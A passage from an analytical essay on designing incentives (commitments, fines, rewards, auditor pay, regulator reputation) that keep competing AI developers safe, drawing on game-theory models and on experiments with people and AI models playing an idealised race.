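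Committed non-punishers are the scheme's weak point because they can replace committed punishers by chance, just as always-safe developers can replace ordinary punishers. At a risk of 0.6, a cheat that meets a non-punisher earns 61, and the non-punisher earns almost nothing. Han and colleagues suggest damaging a cheat's public reputation where slowing it is too inefficient to deter it. The main results held when selection was ten times weaker or stronger.

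In the published version, Han and colleagues compare the scheme with soft law, meaning guidelines, codes of conduct and private standards that governments don't directly enforce. Joining is voluntary in both, but a developer that joins the scheme accepts sanctions if it breaks its commitment, and the results depend on those sanctions.

Han and colleagues leave agreements among more than two developers to future work. The payoffs above suggest that an all-or-nothing agreement could work for five similar developers, since each earns 20 with it and 12 without it. However, any one developer could cancel it by refusing to join. If the agreement could begin with four members, no single developer could block it, but the fifth would be free to win the race. A four-member agreement would therefore protect its members only if they could slow the outsider down.

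Developers can also make pledges about the prize rather than their conduct. Under the Windfall Clause, an earlier proposal that Han and colleagues discuss, developers promise in advance to give much of any exceptionally large profit to society. If the winner had to give away half the prize, the gap in a race of five would fall from 40 to 20. A smaller gap makes every other incentive cheaper, but sharing the prize can't close the gap alone, because it reduces the reward for winning safely by the same proportion.

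### Bringing in a developer that gains by refusing

In the dilemma region, similar developers all gain from an agreement, but a developer with a lead may not. For example, one of five developers might have a 50% chance of finishing first if all race unsafely. If all develop safely, the extra time lets the others catch up, and the leader's chance falls to 25%. The leader's expected payoff is then 30 per round from the unsafe race and 25 from the safe one, so it refuses to pledge.

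The other four developers could pay the leader to join. If the four have equal chances, each expects 7.5 from the unsafe race and 18.75 from the safe one. Together they gain 45, far more than the 5 the leader loses by joining. But every developer would then have a reason to present itself as a reluctant leader. A penalty of slightly more than 5 for refusing would also get the leader to join, without rewarding such claims.

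Climate policy offers a precedent for a small penalty of this kind. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, proposes that a group of countries agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on imports from countries outside it. In his model, only agreements with minimal emissions cuts can be stable without a penalty on outsiders, but small tariffs can sustain a large group with substantial cuts.

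A small tariff can be enough because it applies to all trade with members, and that trade is large relative to the cost of joining. For example, joining might have a net cost of $10 billion a year for a country that exports $500 billion a year to members. If its exporters bore all of a 3% tariff, staying out would cost $15 billion a year, so the country would join. Members also collect the revenue, so the tariff costs them less than a penalty that slows their own development.

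The precedent fits a long AI race better than a short one. In the short race of five, if the others stay safe, an outsider expects 60 and a member 20. Shutting a violator out of ordinary trade would hardly affect that gap, because its market income is only about 1 per round. Members would have to restrict access to the prize itself, for instance by refusing to let an outsider sell the winning system in their markets. Those markets must therefore account for more than two thirds of the prize, whereas one sixth would be enough with only two developers. Like late fines, these restrictions don't deter a developer that expects winning to put it beyond punishment.

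A penalty on refusing also weakens the protection against over-regulation. With an all-or-nothing agreement among five similar developers, a penalty of 6 lowers the risk at which they prefer to join from 0.33 to 0.13. This lower threshold is a benefit if accidents also hurt the public, and the designer can set the penalty to reflect the expected harm to others.

Members may also want to exclude other developers. If four members can slow the fifth developer enough to beat it, they split the prize four ways and earn 25 each instead of 20. A club with that much power should have to admit any developer that meets its safety rules, and someone other than the members should decide which developers meet them.

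Penalizing competitors that refuse to join an agreement can lead them to join and cheat instead. Suppose the penalty for refusing is 45, and a member that cheats has a 50% chance of being detected and penalized 60. If the others develop safely, an outsider expects a payoff of 15, a complying member 20 and a cheating member 30. A competitor that would have refused openly now does better by joining and cheating in secret, which is harder to deal with. At that chance of detection, the penalty for cheating would have to exceed 80 to make compliance the best choice.

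## Detecting violations and motivating the enforcer

Every incentive described so far depends on someone who can tell safe development from unsafe and has a reason to reward or punish developers accordingly. Competitors would often rather leave enforcement to each other, and a hired enforcer may earn more by doing the job badly.

### The second-order free-rider problem

Suppose one of five developers violates and the other four are safe. The four win nothing, but each would earn 20 per round if the violator complied. If forcing it to comply costs 30 per round, enforcement is worthwhile for the four as a group because they gain 80 in total. But no developer would pay 30 alone to gain 20. They could split the cost and pay 7.5 each, but each would prefer that the other three pay 10 each.

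A developer that complies but leaves enforcement to others is a second-order free-rider. The always-safe developers that can replace punishers in the race model are an example. Rewards create the same problem, because every developer benefits when a rival becomes safe, whoever provides the reward.

Peer punishment costs nothing when there are no violations. With pool punishment, members pay into an enforcement fund in advance, and the fund costs the same however many violators there are. *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2010) compared the two in a model, which predicted that people would pay into a fund only if they were also punished for not paying.

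Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, compared two ways of funding punishment in groups of five. In each of 25 rounds, players could put €0.50 into a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 3.1 and shared out. Players could also pay €0.50 in advance towards a "police" fund (pool punishment), or €0.50 afterwards for each person they punished (peer punishment). From the eleventh round, players who contributed to the pot but did not pay for enforcement could also be punished. In the eight groups that had both options, a majority paid into the fund in 87.5% of the last ten rounds, and peer punishment almost disappeared.

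The fund was stable but expensive. Players could earn €1.05 each per round if everyone contributed and nobody paid for enforcement, but only €0.55 if everyone also paid into the fund. In groups that had only the fund, average earnings fell by about a third once non-payers faced punishment. The researchers deliberately kept the fund inefficient to see whether players would choose stability over higher earnings, so the loss is a poor guide to what a real regulator would cost.

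Developers that want to enforce an agreement themselves should therefore collect the money in advance and make payment a condition of membership. In the race of five, with a permanent fund costing 30 per round, each member would pay 6 and keep 14, slightly more than the 12 it would earn if all five raced unsafely.

Rewards may help to start a punishment fund. *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods* (Sasaki, Uchida and Chen, 2015) models a matching fund that rewards cooperation. In the model, the reward fund allows a punishment fund to emerge despite second-order free-riders, and eventually disappears.

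### Competitors, governments and private auditors

Competitors understand the technology, and they have a strong motive to enforce the rules because they lose the prize when a rival cheats. But they would also gain from having a safe rival punished, and they seldom see inside each other's laboratories.

A government can raise taxes and demand access, which removes the free-rider problem among developers. But evaluating advanced AI takes specialists and computing power, and a government has to compete with developers for both. Enforcement across borders is even harder. Han and colleagues point to agreements on climate, timber and fisheries, which were difficult to monitor and enforce because the parties were independent.

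Private auditors could build expertise by serving many developers. But a company that chooses and pays its own auditor may prefer one likely to approve its work. A government that relies on private auditors therefore has to make careful auditing more profitable than careless auditing.

### How to pay an auditor

In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) study a government that cannot observe the quality of the auditors it pays. They add 50 auditors to a population of 50 companies that race in pairs. A strict auditor invests in better tools and staff, so its payoff is 1 lower than a lax auditor's. It detects an unsafe company with probability 0.6, while a lax auditor detects none.

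Each company knows which kind of auditor it has before deciding whether to be safe. A company that the auditor catches must slow to half the speed of a safe one, and then has a one-in-three chance of beating a safe rival. The table uses the running example's setback risk of 0.6 and speed advantage of 1.5. It leaves out market income and restores the speed advantage to one entry where the published formula omits it.

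| Average payoff per round | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, lax auditor | 49 | −1 |
| Unsafe, lax auditor | 60 | 30 |
| Safe, strict auditor | 49 | 39 |
| Unsafe, strict auditor | 44 | 25 |

With a lax auditor, a company earns more by being unsafe, whatever its rival does, but with a strict auditor it earns more by being safe. At this level of risk, a detection rate of about 0.43 would be enough to make safety more profitable. Bova and colleagues find that a rate of about 0.6 works best over the whole dilemma region, because a much higher rate also deters companies from developing fast where doing so would leave them better off.

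The government can pay auditors in three ways:

- A flat payment goes to every auditor for each company it audits.
- A bounty goes only to auditors that catch an unsafe company. Bova and colleagues call this an adversarial incentive.
- A vigilant incentive goes to every auditor, but the government takes it back if it finds that the auditor missed an unsafe company.

The next table gives a strict auditor's profit minus a lax auditor's profit when the payment is 1.2.

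| Companies' conduct | Flat payment | Bounty | Vigilant incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Always unsafe | −1 | −0.28 | −0.57 |
| Safe only under a strict auditor | −1 | −1 | +0.2 |

A flat payment encourages lax auditing, because strict and lax auditors receive the same amount and lax auditors have lower costs. Increasing the payment only makes lax auditing more profitable.

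A bounty stops working once it deters unsafe companies, though it seems efficient because the government pays only for results. With a bounty of 5, a strict auditor would earn 2 more than a lax one while companies were unsafe. Once those companies became safe, the strict auditor would have nobody to catch and would make a loss of 1. It would then stop investing in strict auditing, and the companies would become unsafe again. In the simulations, no auditor kept investing in strict auditing under a bounty.

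A vigilant incentive pays for deterrence. A strict auditor keeps the payment because its companies are safe, while a lax auditor has to return it because its companies are not. Strict auditing is the better choice when

payment > extra cost of strict auditing / (1 − p²),

where p is the lax auditor's detection rate. The square appears because an auditor with two unsafe companies in a race keeps the payment only if it catches both. If lax auditors detect nothing, the payment must exceed 1. If they detect half of all violations, it must exceed 1.33.

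With a payment of 1.2, many but not all auditors in the dilemma region become strict. Some companies drift into safe development regardless of their auditor, which makes lax auditing more profitable and can allow unsafe development to return. The scheme is also less effective with 10 companies than with 50, which is a drawback when only a few laboratories are racing.

Bova and colleagues find that turning even 20% of the payment into a bounty destroys the scheme's effect, while turning 10% into a bounty only weakens it. The 20% bounty fails because it reduces the amount an auditor can lose by missing a violation from 1.2 to 0.96, which is less than the extra cost of strict auditing. The 10% bounty reduces it only to 1.08. A larger total payment would leave room for a larger bounty.

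Bounties also give auditors a reason to invent or exaggerate violations, especially when real ones are rare. Bova and colleagues do not extend this criticism to bug bounties, which software companies pay to outsiders who find flaws in their products. The company offers the money itself and usually faces no penalty for the flaw. If a regulator punished companies for flaws found this way, adversarial incentives could become a problem again.

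### Who checks the auditor

A vigilant incentive works only if the government finds out about violations that auditors miss. If it discovers a quarter of them, a lax auditor expects to lose a quarter of its payment, so the payment must exceed 4 instead of 1. The government therefore needs its own monitoring, but it can focus on incidents and spot checks rather than audit every company.

The companies may also offer the auditor more than the government does. In the example, a company racing a safe rival gains 11 per round if its auditor lets it be unsafe. A strict auditor earns only 0.2 more than a lax one, so a small share of the company's gain could persuade it to be lax. Bova and colleagues acknowledge this danger but do not model it. They argue that a company would find it harder to win over many auditors than a single regulator. That protection is weak if the company can choose its auditor,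 because it then needs to win over only one.

Making auditors liable for accidents they negligently failed to prevent would strengthen their incentive to audit carefully. In the model, a large enough penalty eliminates lax auditing at all but the lowest risks. But if careful auditors also face large penalties for violations they could not have found, they may leave the market.

Bova and colleagues also compare private auditors with a government regulator that is always strict and has the same detection rate. The regulator deters unsafe development throughout the dilemma region, whereas private auditors leave some of it undeterred. At low risks, however, the regulator keeps punishing companies that would be better off developing fast. Most auditors give up strict auditing in these cases, because they cannot deter those companies and would lose the payment. Avoiding this over-regulation is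 the auditors' main advantage in the model, but it matters much less when accidents harm outsiders.

### Regulators and the users who trust them

Public regulators also need a motive. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models users, developers and regulators as three populations. Users decide whether to trust and adopt an AI system, developers decide whether to make it safe, and regulators decide whether to enforce the rules. Members of each population imitate the most successful members of that population.

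In their main example, safety costs a developer 0.5, and an effective regulator's punishment costs a violator 1.5. Effective regulation costs the regulator 0.5, plus 0.5 for each violator it punishes. The regulator receives funding of 4 whenever users adopt the system, whether or not it enforced anything. It therefore always does better by not enforcing the rules, even if the punishment for developers is harsher.

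One solution is to reward regulators for catching violators. Suppose all users adopt AI and the reward is worth 1.5 to a regulator after the cost of punishing. Regulators then benefit from enforcing only while more than a third of developers are unsafe, and developers benefit from being safe only while more than a third of regulators enforce. This creates a cycle in which regulators enforce, developers become safe, regulators relax, and developers become unsafe again.

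This reward is a bounty, and it achieves more here than in the auditing model, though still only periods of safety. Developers in this model cannot see in advance whether their regulator is effective, so some violators remain for good regulators to catch.

How well the reward works also depends on how much unsafe AI harms users. If unsafe AI still benefits them somewhat, they adopt it whatever regulators do. If it harms them as much as safe AI benefits them, they adopt AI only when more than half of developers are safe, and if it harms them three times that much, only when more than three quarters are. In the simulations, when unsafe AI harmed users, rewarding regulators did not produce lasting trust, and users did not adopt AI.

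Users can give regulators the missing motive to enforce safety by adopting AI only when its regulator has a good reputation. A regulator that neglects its job then saves the enforcement cost of 0.5 but loses its funding of 4. If all developers are safe, the funding covers the cost of enforcement once an eighth of users are willing to adopt AI on this condition, even if the rest never adopt it. Alalawi and colleagues find that such users can sustain safe development and effective regulation whether or not unsafe AI would harm them.

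The solution fails when regulation is too expensive. With a cost of 5, an effective regulator loses 1 even if every user rewards it with adoption. Discerning users then refuse AI because nobody regulates it, and miss out on systems that would have been useful to them despite being unsafe. Governments can lower the cost by paying for evaluation staff and equipment. Alalawi and colleagues also recommend registering AI models, so users know which evaluation applies to which system, and asking regulators to publish their tests in advance.

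In their model, users know the regulator's reputation without having to check it, and no user trusts blindly. In practice, checking a regulator takes effort, and each user would prefer to rely on others to do it, which is another form of second-order free-riding. *Trust or Check?* (2026) treats trust as checking less often. In that model, users who trust completely allow companies to shift more and more risk onto them, so users should keep checking, and easy ways to check are valuable.

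User trust is probably a weak incentive in a short race because, like a tariff on outsiders, it mainly affects market income. Users have more influence if the prize comes from selling them the winning system, and less if a developer can profit from that system without wide adoption.

### Fines and subsidies under perfect enforcement

Choosing between fines and subsidies would be simpler if a regulator could detect every violation. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, the earlier model of a supplier and the competing firms that use its AI, Tsoy assumes that audits with large enough fines ensure compliance at a fixed administrative cost.

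| Measure | Investment in safety | Profits | Public money needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum safety level with audits and fines | Rises if the minimum exceeds what firms would provide anyway | Fall if the minimum is strict | Administrative costs only |
| Larger fines for accidents | Rises | Fall | No subsidy budget |
| Subsidies for safety investment | Rises | Rise | Cost of the subsidy |

The supplier may invest too little in safety because it must bargain over its fee and receives only part of the value of a safer model. A moderate minimum standard for the supplier can therefore raise both safety and the industry's profits. A subsidy to the supplier can have the same effect, and the government could recover part of the cost by taxing the firms that benefit. Subsidising those firms raises total investment in safety if they already invest in it themselves, but the subsidy should go to the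 supplier if they leave safety entirely to it.

The comparison covers accidents such as a travel agency's chatbot giving poor legal advice. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, and the model has no prize for finishing first. The assumption of perfect enforcement also favours audits and fines, since it leaves out what a government must spend to motivate auditors and find what they miss.

### When the enforcer makes mistakes

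Fining compliers by mistake raises the fine needed to deter violators, possibly beyond what developers can pay. Suppose an audit catches 60% of violators, the payoff gap is 10 per round, and a developer can pay at most 40.

| Compliers wrongly fined | Violators' expected payment minus compliers', with a fine of 40 | Fine needed to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 17 |
| 20% | 16 | 25 |
| 40% | 8 | 50 |
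| 60% | 0 | No fine is enough |

When 40% of compliant developers are wrongly fined, no fine a developer can afford is large enough to make safety worthwhile. Reducing that rate to 20% makes safety worthwhile without raising the fine.

A larger fine may cause more mistakes, for instance if auditors receive a share of it and so gain more from false accusations. Suppose the government doubles the fine from 40 to 80 and the share of compliers wrongly fined rises from 20% to 40%. If the difference between what violators and compliers expect to pay stays at 16, the incentive to comply is no stronger. But a safe developer now expects to lose 32 per round to mistaken fines instead of 8, and may leave the race or refuse to cooperate with auditors.

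Most fines can fall on compliant developers even when the audit deters violations. If nine of ten developers comply, and the audit wrongly fines 20% of compliers and catches 60% of violators, it fines 1.8 compliers and 0.6 violators on average. The share of fines that are mistaken grows as more developers comply.

A second audit can protect compliers, but it requires a somewhat larger fine. If the government fines a developer only when two independent audits both find a violation, the chance of a fine falls from 60% to 36% for violators and from 20% to 4% for compliers. The fine needed to close a gap of 10 rises from 25 to about 31, but a complier's expected loss falls from 5 to 1.25. The audits must be independent because auditors that use the same flawed test will make the same mistakes.

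Audit errors weaken rewards as much as they weaken fines. If compliers pass an audit 80% of the time and violators 40% of the time, a reward of 25 for passing gives compliers an expected advantage of 10 over violators, the same as a fine of 25 for failing. But with a reward, a wrongly failed complier misses the payment and is no worse off than without the scheme, while the provider pays for every violator that passes.

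## Testing the design against how people and AI models behave

The calculations behind an incentive assume that developers will do less of something when they gain less from it. Researchers can't run controlled trials on AI companies, but they have run small versions of the race with volunteers and AI models. Older experiments compare rewards with punishments in simpler games.

### People in a two-player race

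In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited volunteers online and asked each to run a company racing against one other company. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved a company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. Players earned between 0.6 and 2.4 points per round, as in the race model. They could see each other's previous choice, earnings, progress and accumulated risk.

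From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, which gives an expected length of nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. Only a winner could then suffer a setback, which wiped out everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

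The maximum risk greatly affects what a player can expect. The table shows how many points a player gains or loses over the whole race by always being unsafe instead of always safe.

| Maximum setback risk | Against an always-safe rival | Against an always-unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +50 | +56 |
| 60% | −10 | +22 |
| 90% | −47 | +1 |

Under strong selection, the evolutionary model of this game predicts that unsafe play collapses once the maximum risk is somewhat above 60%. But from the second round on, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time at maximum risks of both 60% and 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered the comparison between these two risk levels as their main one before collecting the data.

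At a maximum risk of 10%, the unsafe share was 64%. (One figure caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the summary statistics and regressions both show more unsafe play at 10%.) This difference is less certain than it looks, partly because the researchers added the 10% condition later and 69% of its participants were South African, compared with 23% and 43% in the other two conditions. The difference is also significant only in a simple comparison of averages, not in regressions that adjust for personal characteristics and for the influence of paired players on each other.

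Participants' attitudes to risk didn't predict how often they made unsafe choices either. The study measured these attitudes before the race by having each participant pick one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to a coin toss between 2 and 70.

The experiment also gives a rough estimate of selection intensity, which designers need for the cost formulas. With random experimentation set at 5%, the model fitted the participants' behavior best at an intensity of 0.01. At that value, a player that compares itself with someone who earned 50 points more would copy that person only 62% of the time. The estimate rests on only three treatment medians, but it suggests that formulas for very strong selection overstate how sharply people respond to payoffs.

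### What the result means for punishment

Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% lowers the expected payoff from constant unsafe play by 36 points against a safe rival and 20 against an unsafe one. A fine of the same expected size might still work where the higher risk failed, because two features of the game make the accident risk a weaker deterrent.

Fernández Domingos and Han point out that a player can beat a safe rival by half a step, at almost no risk, by being unsafe in just one round and safe afterwards. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, this player expects 103 points, compared with 59 for staying safe. When the maximum risk is 90%, the player still expects 99 points. The gain from one well-timed violation therefore falls only from 44 points to 40, which may be why participants hardly reacted to the higher risk.

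Losers also escape the setback. A player with no hope of catching up earns 1.4 points more in each round by being unsafe, whatever the maximum risk. A regulator that fined every skipped precaution would penalize losers as well as winners, but the risk in the experiment is closer to a penalty that applies only after an accident.

People may also react differently to a regulator's fine than to bad luck, since they learn from a fine that someone is watching and disapproves. Punishment could therefore still work in a race, but the experiment shows that a designer shouldn't assume people will respond to a change in expected payoffs just because it is large.

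### Responding to the rival

After these null results, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. They had not preregistered this analysis. The table gives the main coefficients from their fullest regression. A multiplier above 1 means participants were more likely to choose unsafe development.

| Predictor | Coefficient | Multiplier on the odds of an unsafe choice |
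|---|---|---|
| Rival was unsafe in the previous round | 0.607 (p = 0.002) | 1.8 |
| Participant was one step further ahead | −0.296 (p = 0.048) | 0.74 |
| Participant was unsafe in the first round | 0.217 (p below 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Participant was unsafe in the previous round | −0.193 (not significant) | 0.82 |

The first coefficient applies to a participant who had just made a safe move and had an average lead. If such a participant had a 50% chance of making an unsafe move after the rival made a safe one, the chance would be 65% after the rival made an unsafe one.

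The evidence on race position is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The coefficient of −0.296 applies only when both players had just been safe, and it is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.113) if the regression leaves out the first-round choice. In the other cases, the association is the sum of this coefficient and the relevant interaction terms.

| Previous round | Change in log-odds for each step ahead |
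|---|---|
| Both safe | −0.296 |
| Participant safe, rival unsafe | −0.078 |
| Participant unsafe, rival safe | +0.170 |
| Both unsafe | +0.205 |

After making an unsafe move themselves, participants who were behind were, if anything, slightly less likely to make another. A violator has by definition just made an unsafe move, so this result gives little support to the earlier concern that slowing a violator might provoke more violations by putting it behind. But no participant was slowed as a punishment, which may feel different from being overtaken by a rival.

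The link to the rival's last move also depends on the method. In the preregistered type of regression, which gives each pair its own baseline, the coefficient falls to 0.282 (p = 0.057), and the strongest predictor is the participant's own last move. Participants who had just been unsafe were more likely to switch to safe development. Part of the apparent reaction to the rival may therefore come from pairs where both players had settled into unsafe play.

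If people do match their rivals, an incentive that persuades one developer to be safe could influence the others without further payment, which would make incentives in the first rounds especially valuable. Early incentives are therefore worth testing, but there isn't yet enough evidence to rely on them. Each move depends on everything that came before it, so these regressions can't isolate the effect of a single choice. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the unsafe play came from competition itself.

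### AI models in the same race

A designer might want to test incentives on AI models because they are cheaper and faster than human volunteers. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models stand in for people in this race. Both researchers from the human experiment also worked on this study. The team gave seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic the same payoffs, stopping rule and risk levels, and compared 60 records of play from each model with those of 340 people. Each model played against copies of itself.

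Over the first five rounds, people were unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22%, Claude Opus 5 at 33% and GPT-5.4-nano at 54%.

The models also reacted differently to risk. The next table gives the unsafe share at each maximum risk for the five models with published figures, alongside the human results and the evolutionary prediction under strong selection.

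| Player | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary prediction | 99.2% | 98.0% | 1.9% |
| People, from the second round | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |

Claude Opus 5 chose unsafe development in nearly every decision when the accident risk was lowest and in almost none when it was highest. A designer who used that model to simulate developers would conclude that a high accident risk deters almost all unsafe development. The same designer would conclude from GPT-5.4-nano that risk makes no difference, and from GPT-5-nano that developers hardly need an incentive to be safe.

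GPT-5.4-nano came within two percentage points of the human average, but the rival's previous move predicted its choices much less well than it predicted people's. That move carried 48% of the predictive weight in a statistical model of human choices, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. Even the model of human choices predicted individual choices only slightly better than chance, so these shares describe behaviour only roughly.

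Pham and colleagues also sorted the records into eleven common patterns of moves and race positions. People's records covered all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two. This lack of variety matters when setting the size of an incentive, because if simulated developers all have the same tipping point, an incentive just above it will seem to work on everyone. Real developers may include some who would comply without the incentive and others who would need a much larger one.

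### How prompts change the result

Instructions to a model can have a much larger effect than the incentive under test. Pham and colleagues told models to play executives with one of six attitudes to risk. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, average unsafe play stayed between 49% and 62% across the full range of measured risk preferences. A persona is a strong instruction to behave in a certain way, so a simulation with "cautious" and "bold" companies mostly reproduces the behavior its designer specified.

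A model may also play the game without understanding it. The researchers checked this with 685 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model that is not one of the seven models.

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Recalling a rule | 97.4% |
| Looking up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Scoring the end of a race | 53.3% |
| Working out the current state of the race | 37.0% |
| Updating the state after a round | 22.2% |
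| Calculating an expected payoff | 16.7% |

Giving the model a verified calculation raised its accuracy from 52% to 76%. In a separate comparison, a card showing the immediate consequences of each choice raised its unsafe play from 52% to 61%, although the rules had not changed. Retelling the same game as a different story changed the share of unsafe play by up to 34 percentage points. Larger models may track the race much better, but Pham and colleagues do not report testing this for the seven models they compared with people. Five of the seven come from their makers' smaller, cheaper lines, so the results are only weak evidence about the most capable systems.

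The study also extends the race to three, four and five companies, using the two smaller OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither rate rose steadily, even though the gain from violating grows with the number of companies. There were only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size, and adding companies also changed the payoffs in each round and lengthened the prompt. We therefore can't tell from these results whether larger races need larger incentives.

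Simulated developers are useful for finding loopholes. If a simulation shows that playing one unsafe round beats a safe rival, the designer can check the arithmetic and change the rule, whether or not people would have found the loophole. But these results give no reason to trust simulations to estimate how many developers will comply.

### Rewards, punishments and both

Neither race study included a reward or sanction. For evidence on those, a designer has to turn to games without a race.

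Andreoni, Harbaugh and Vesterlund (2003), in *The Carrot or the Stick*, compared rewards, punishments and both together in a two-player game. One player, the proposer, divided $2.40 and had to give the other, the responder, at least 40 cents. The responder could then pay 1 cent for every 5 cents of change to the proposer's earnings. Depending on the version, responders could only reward, only punish, do both or do neither. Participants made ten decisions and never met the same partner twice.

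At these prices, a responder can reward a generous offer for little money. A proposer who offers half instead of the minimum gives up 80 cents, and the responder can make up that loss for 16 cents. The responder would then have $1.04, compared with 40 cents from the minimum offer. But the responder decides whether to pay after receiving the offer and gains nothing by paying, so the proposer has to trust that the reward will come.

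Andreoni and colleagues found that rewards alone had little influence on offers, while punishments alone had some. The two together had a large effect, and responders' willingness to reward depended on whether they could also punish. In the theory of switching, combining the instruments saves the provider money. This experiment suggests that rewards and punishments can also make each other more effective. It doesn't test switching from one to the other, because responders in the combined version could use both throughout.

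Rewards did better in a longer game. Discover's *Carrots trump sticks for fostering cooperation* describes an experiment in which David Rand of Harvard asked groups to play a public goods game over many rounds. Groups cooperated more when their members could either reward or punish each other, but the groups with rewards earned far more. Repetition probably helps explain the contrast with the two-person game, since players who will meet again have a reason to return a favour.

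Adding a second incentive can also weaken the first. Fuster and Meier, in *Another Hidden Cost of Incentives*, paid people to contribute to a public good in groups whose members could punish each other. Members punished free-riders less harshly when there were payments, and contributions were no higher than without payments. Paying AI developers to be safe might similarly make competitors more tolerant of violations. A government should therefore check whether peer pressure is already working before it adds a reward.

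Aquino, Gazzale and Jacobson studied a game in which one player sends another a wage and can punish poor cooperation. Punishment worked best when it was strong and the punisher had publicly committed to it in advance. Without that commitment, even fairly strong punishment failed to increase cooperation. One reason is that players who could punish offered lower wages, and the recipients responded to this lack of trust by cooperating less. A regulator that gains the power to fine should therefore be careful about withdrawing support for compliant developers at the same time.

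### When punishment lowers welfare

Most experiments change one or two features of a game and hold the rest fixed, so it is hard to tell why their results differ. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) varied 14 features at once. They recruited 7,100 people for 360 versions of the game, with two to 20 players and one to 30 rounds. They paired each version that allowed punishment with an otherwise identical version that did not.

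They scored each group's earnings on a scale where 0 is what it would earn if nobody contributed and 1 is what it would earn if everyone contributed everything. The first set of games covered 320 versions with one group each. The second set was a preregistered check on 40 new versions with 8 to 12 groups each.

| Result, without and with punishment | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution | 73% and 80% | 74% and 82% |
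| Average welfare score | 0.71 and 0.63 | 0.72 and 0.68 |
| Largest fall in welfare | 0.78 and 0.44 | 0.72 and 0.40 |
| Largest rise in welfare | 0.56 and 0.80 | 0.63 and 0.81 |

Punishment reliably raised contributions, but on average the groups ended up poorer. In the first set, the extra contributions should have added about 0.07 to the welfare score. Instead, the score fell by 0.08, so punishing and being punished took away roughly 0.15. The average fall in the second set was smaller and just missed statistical significance (p = 0.056).

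The same power to punish raised welfare by 43% in some games and cut it by 44% in others, so the range matters more to a designer than the averages. Alsobay and colleagues trained a statistical model on the first set and used it to predict welfare with punishment in the second, where it explained 53% of the variation. They also asked 53 academics and 500 other people to make the same predictions. Each group's average forecast was barely better than always guessing the mean, and no individual beat the model. Expert judgement alone is therefore a poor basis for deciding whether to let competitors punish each other.

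Whether players could chat was by far the most useful predictor. The model's error rose by 60% when the researchers scrambled that information, compared with 18% when they scrambled whether money started in the common pot or in private accounts, 11.5% for the number of rounds and 4.6% for whether players could also reward each other.

Punishment consistently had better results in games where players could also communicate or reward each other. Longer games helped only if players could talk, and helped less if players could see each other's earnings. Players who talk can agree on what deserves punishment and avoid punishing the same person too much. This suggests that developers in an AI race should discuss and agree on the rules before anyone gains the power to enforce them.

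The predictions hardly changed whether each coin spent on punishment cost the punished player one coin or four. This seems to conflict with the race model, where a punishment that slows the violator much more than the punisher works far better than one that slows both equally. There are two reasons not to apply this finding to races. Alsobay and colleagues note that their statistical model may have missed a real effect. Stronger punishment can also change who wins a race, whereas in a public goods game it takes away more money.

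These experiments also concern punishment by peers. A regulator doesn't need to punish out of anger or worry about retaliation from a fellow player, so some of the waste may disappear, but the experiments don't measure how much.

### What a direct test would need

The race experiment with human participants would need only a few changes to test an incentive. Researchers could keep the maximum risk at 60% and add a fine for each unsafe round, a reward for each safe round, or both. The experimenter should pay the rewards and impose the fines, since the main question is how an institution should act. *The Carrot vs. the Stick in Work Team Motivation* (Dickinson, 2001) offers a model for these incentives, with prizes for high contributors and fines for low ones in teams of four.

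With a fine of 10 points for each unsafe round, a player who is always unsafe would lose 90 points in a nine-round race, far more than the 22 it gains against an unsafe rival. But a player who is unsafe just once loses only 10 points and gains 44 against a safe rival. The test should therefore include fines above and below 44 points. If only the small fines failed to deter unsafe play, that would support the payoff calculation, but if a fine of 60 also failed, that would count against it.

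Rewards have the same problem. If each safe round earns 10 points, an opportunist loses only 10 points by breaking the rule once. Giving 90 points at the end to players with a clean record would make that violation unprofitable, but a player who had already broken the rule would have no reason to return to safety. Comparing the two schedules would show which weakness matters more in practice.

The researchers should also record what the provider spends. A reward of 10 points per safe round would cost about 80 points per race if players stayed as safe as they were at 60%, and 180 if everyone complied, compared with a prize of 100.

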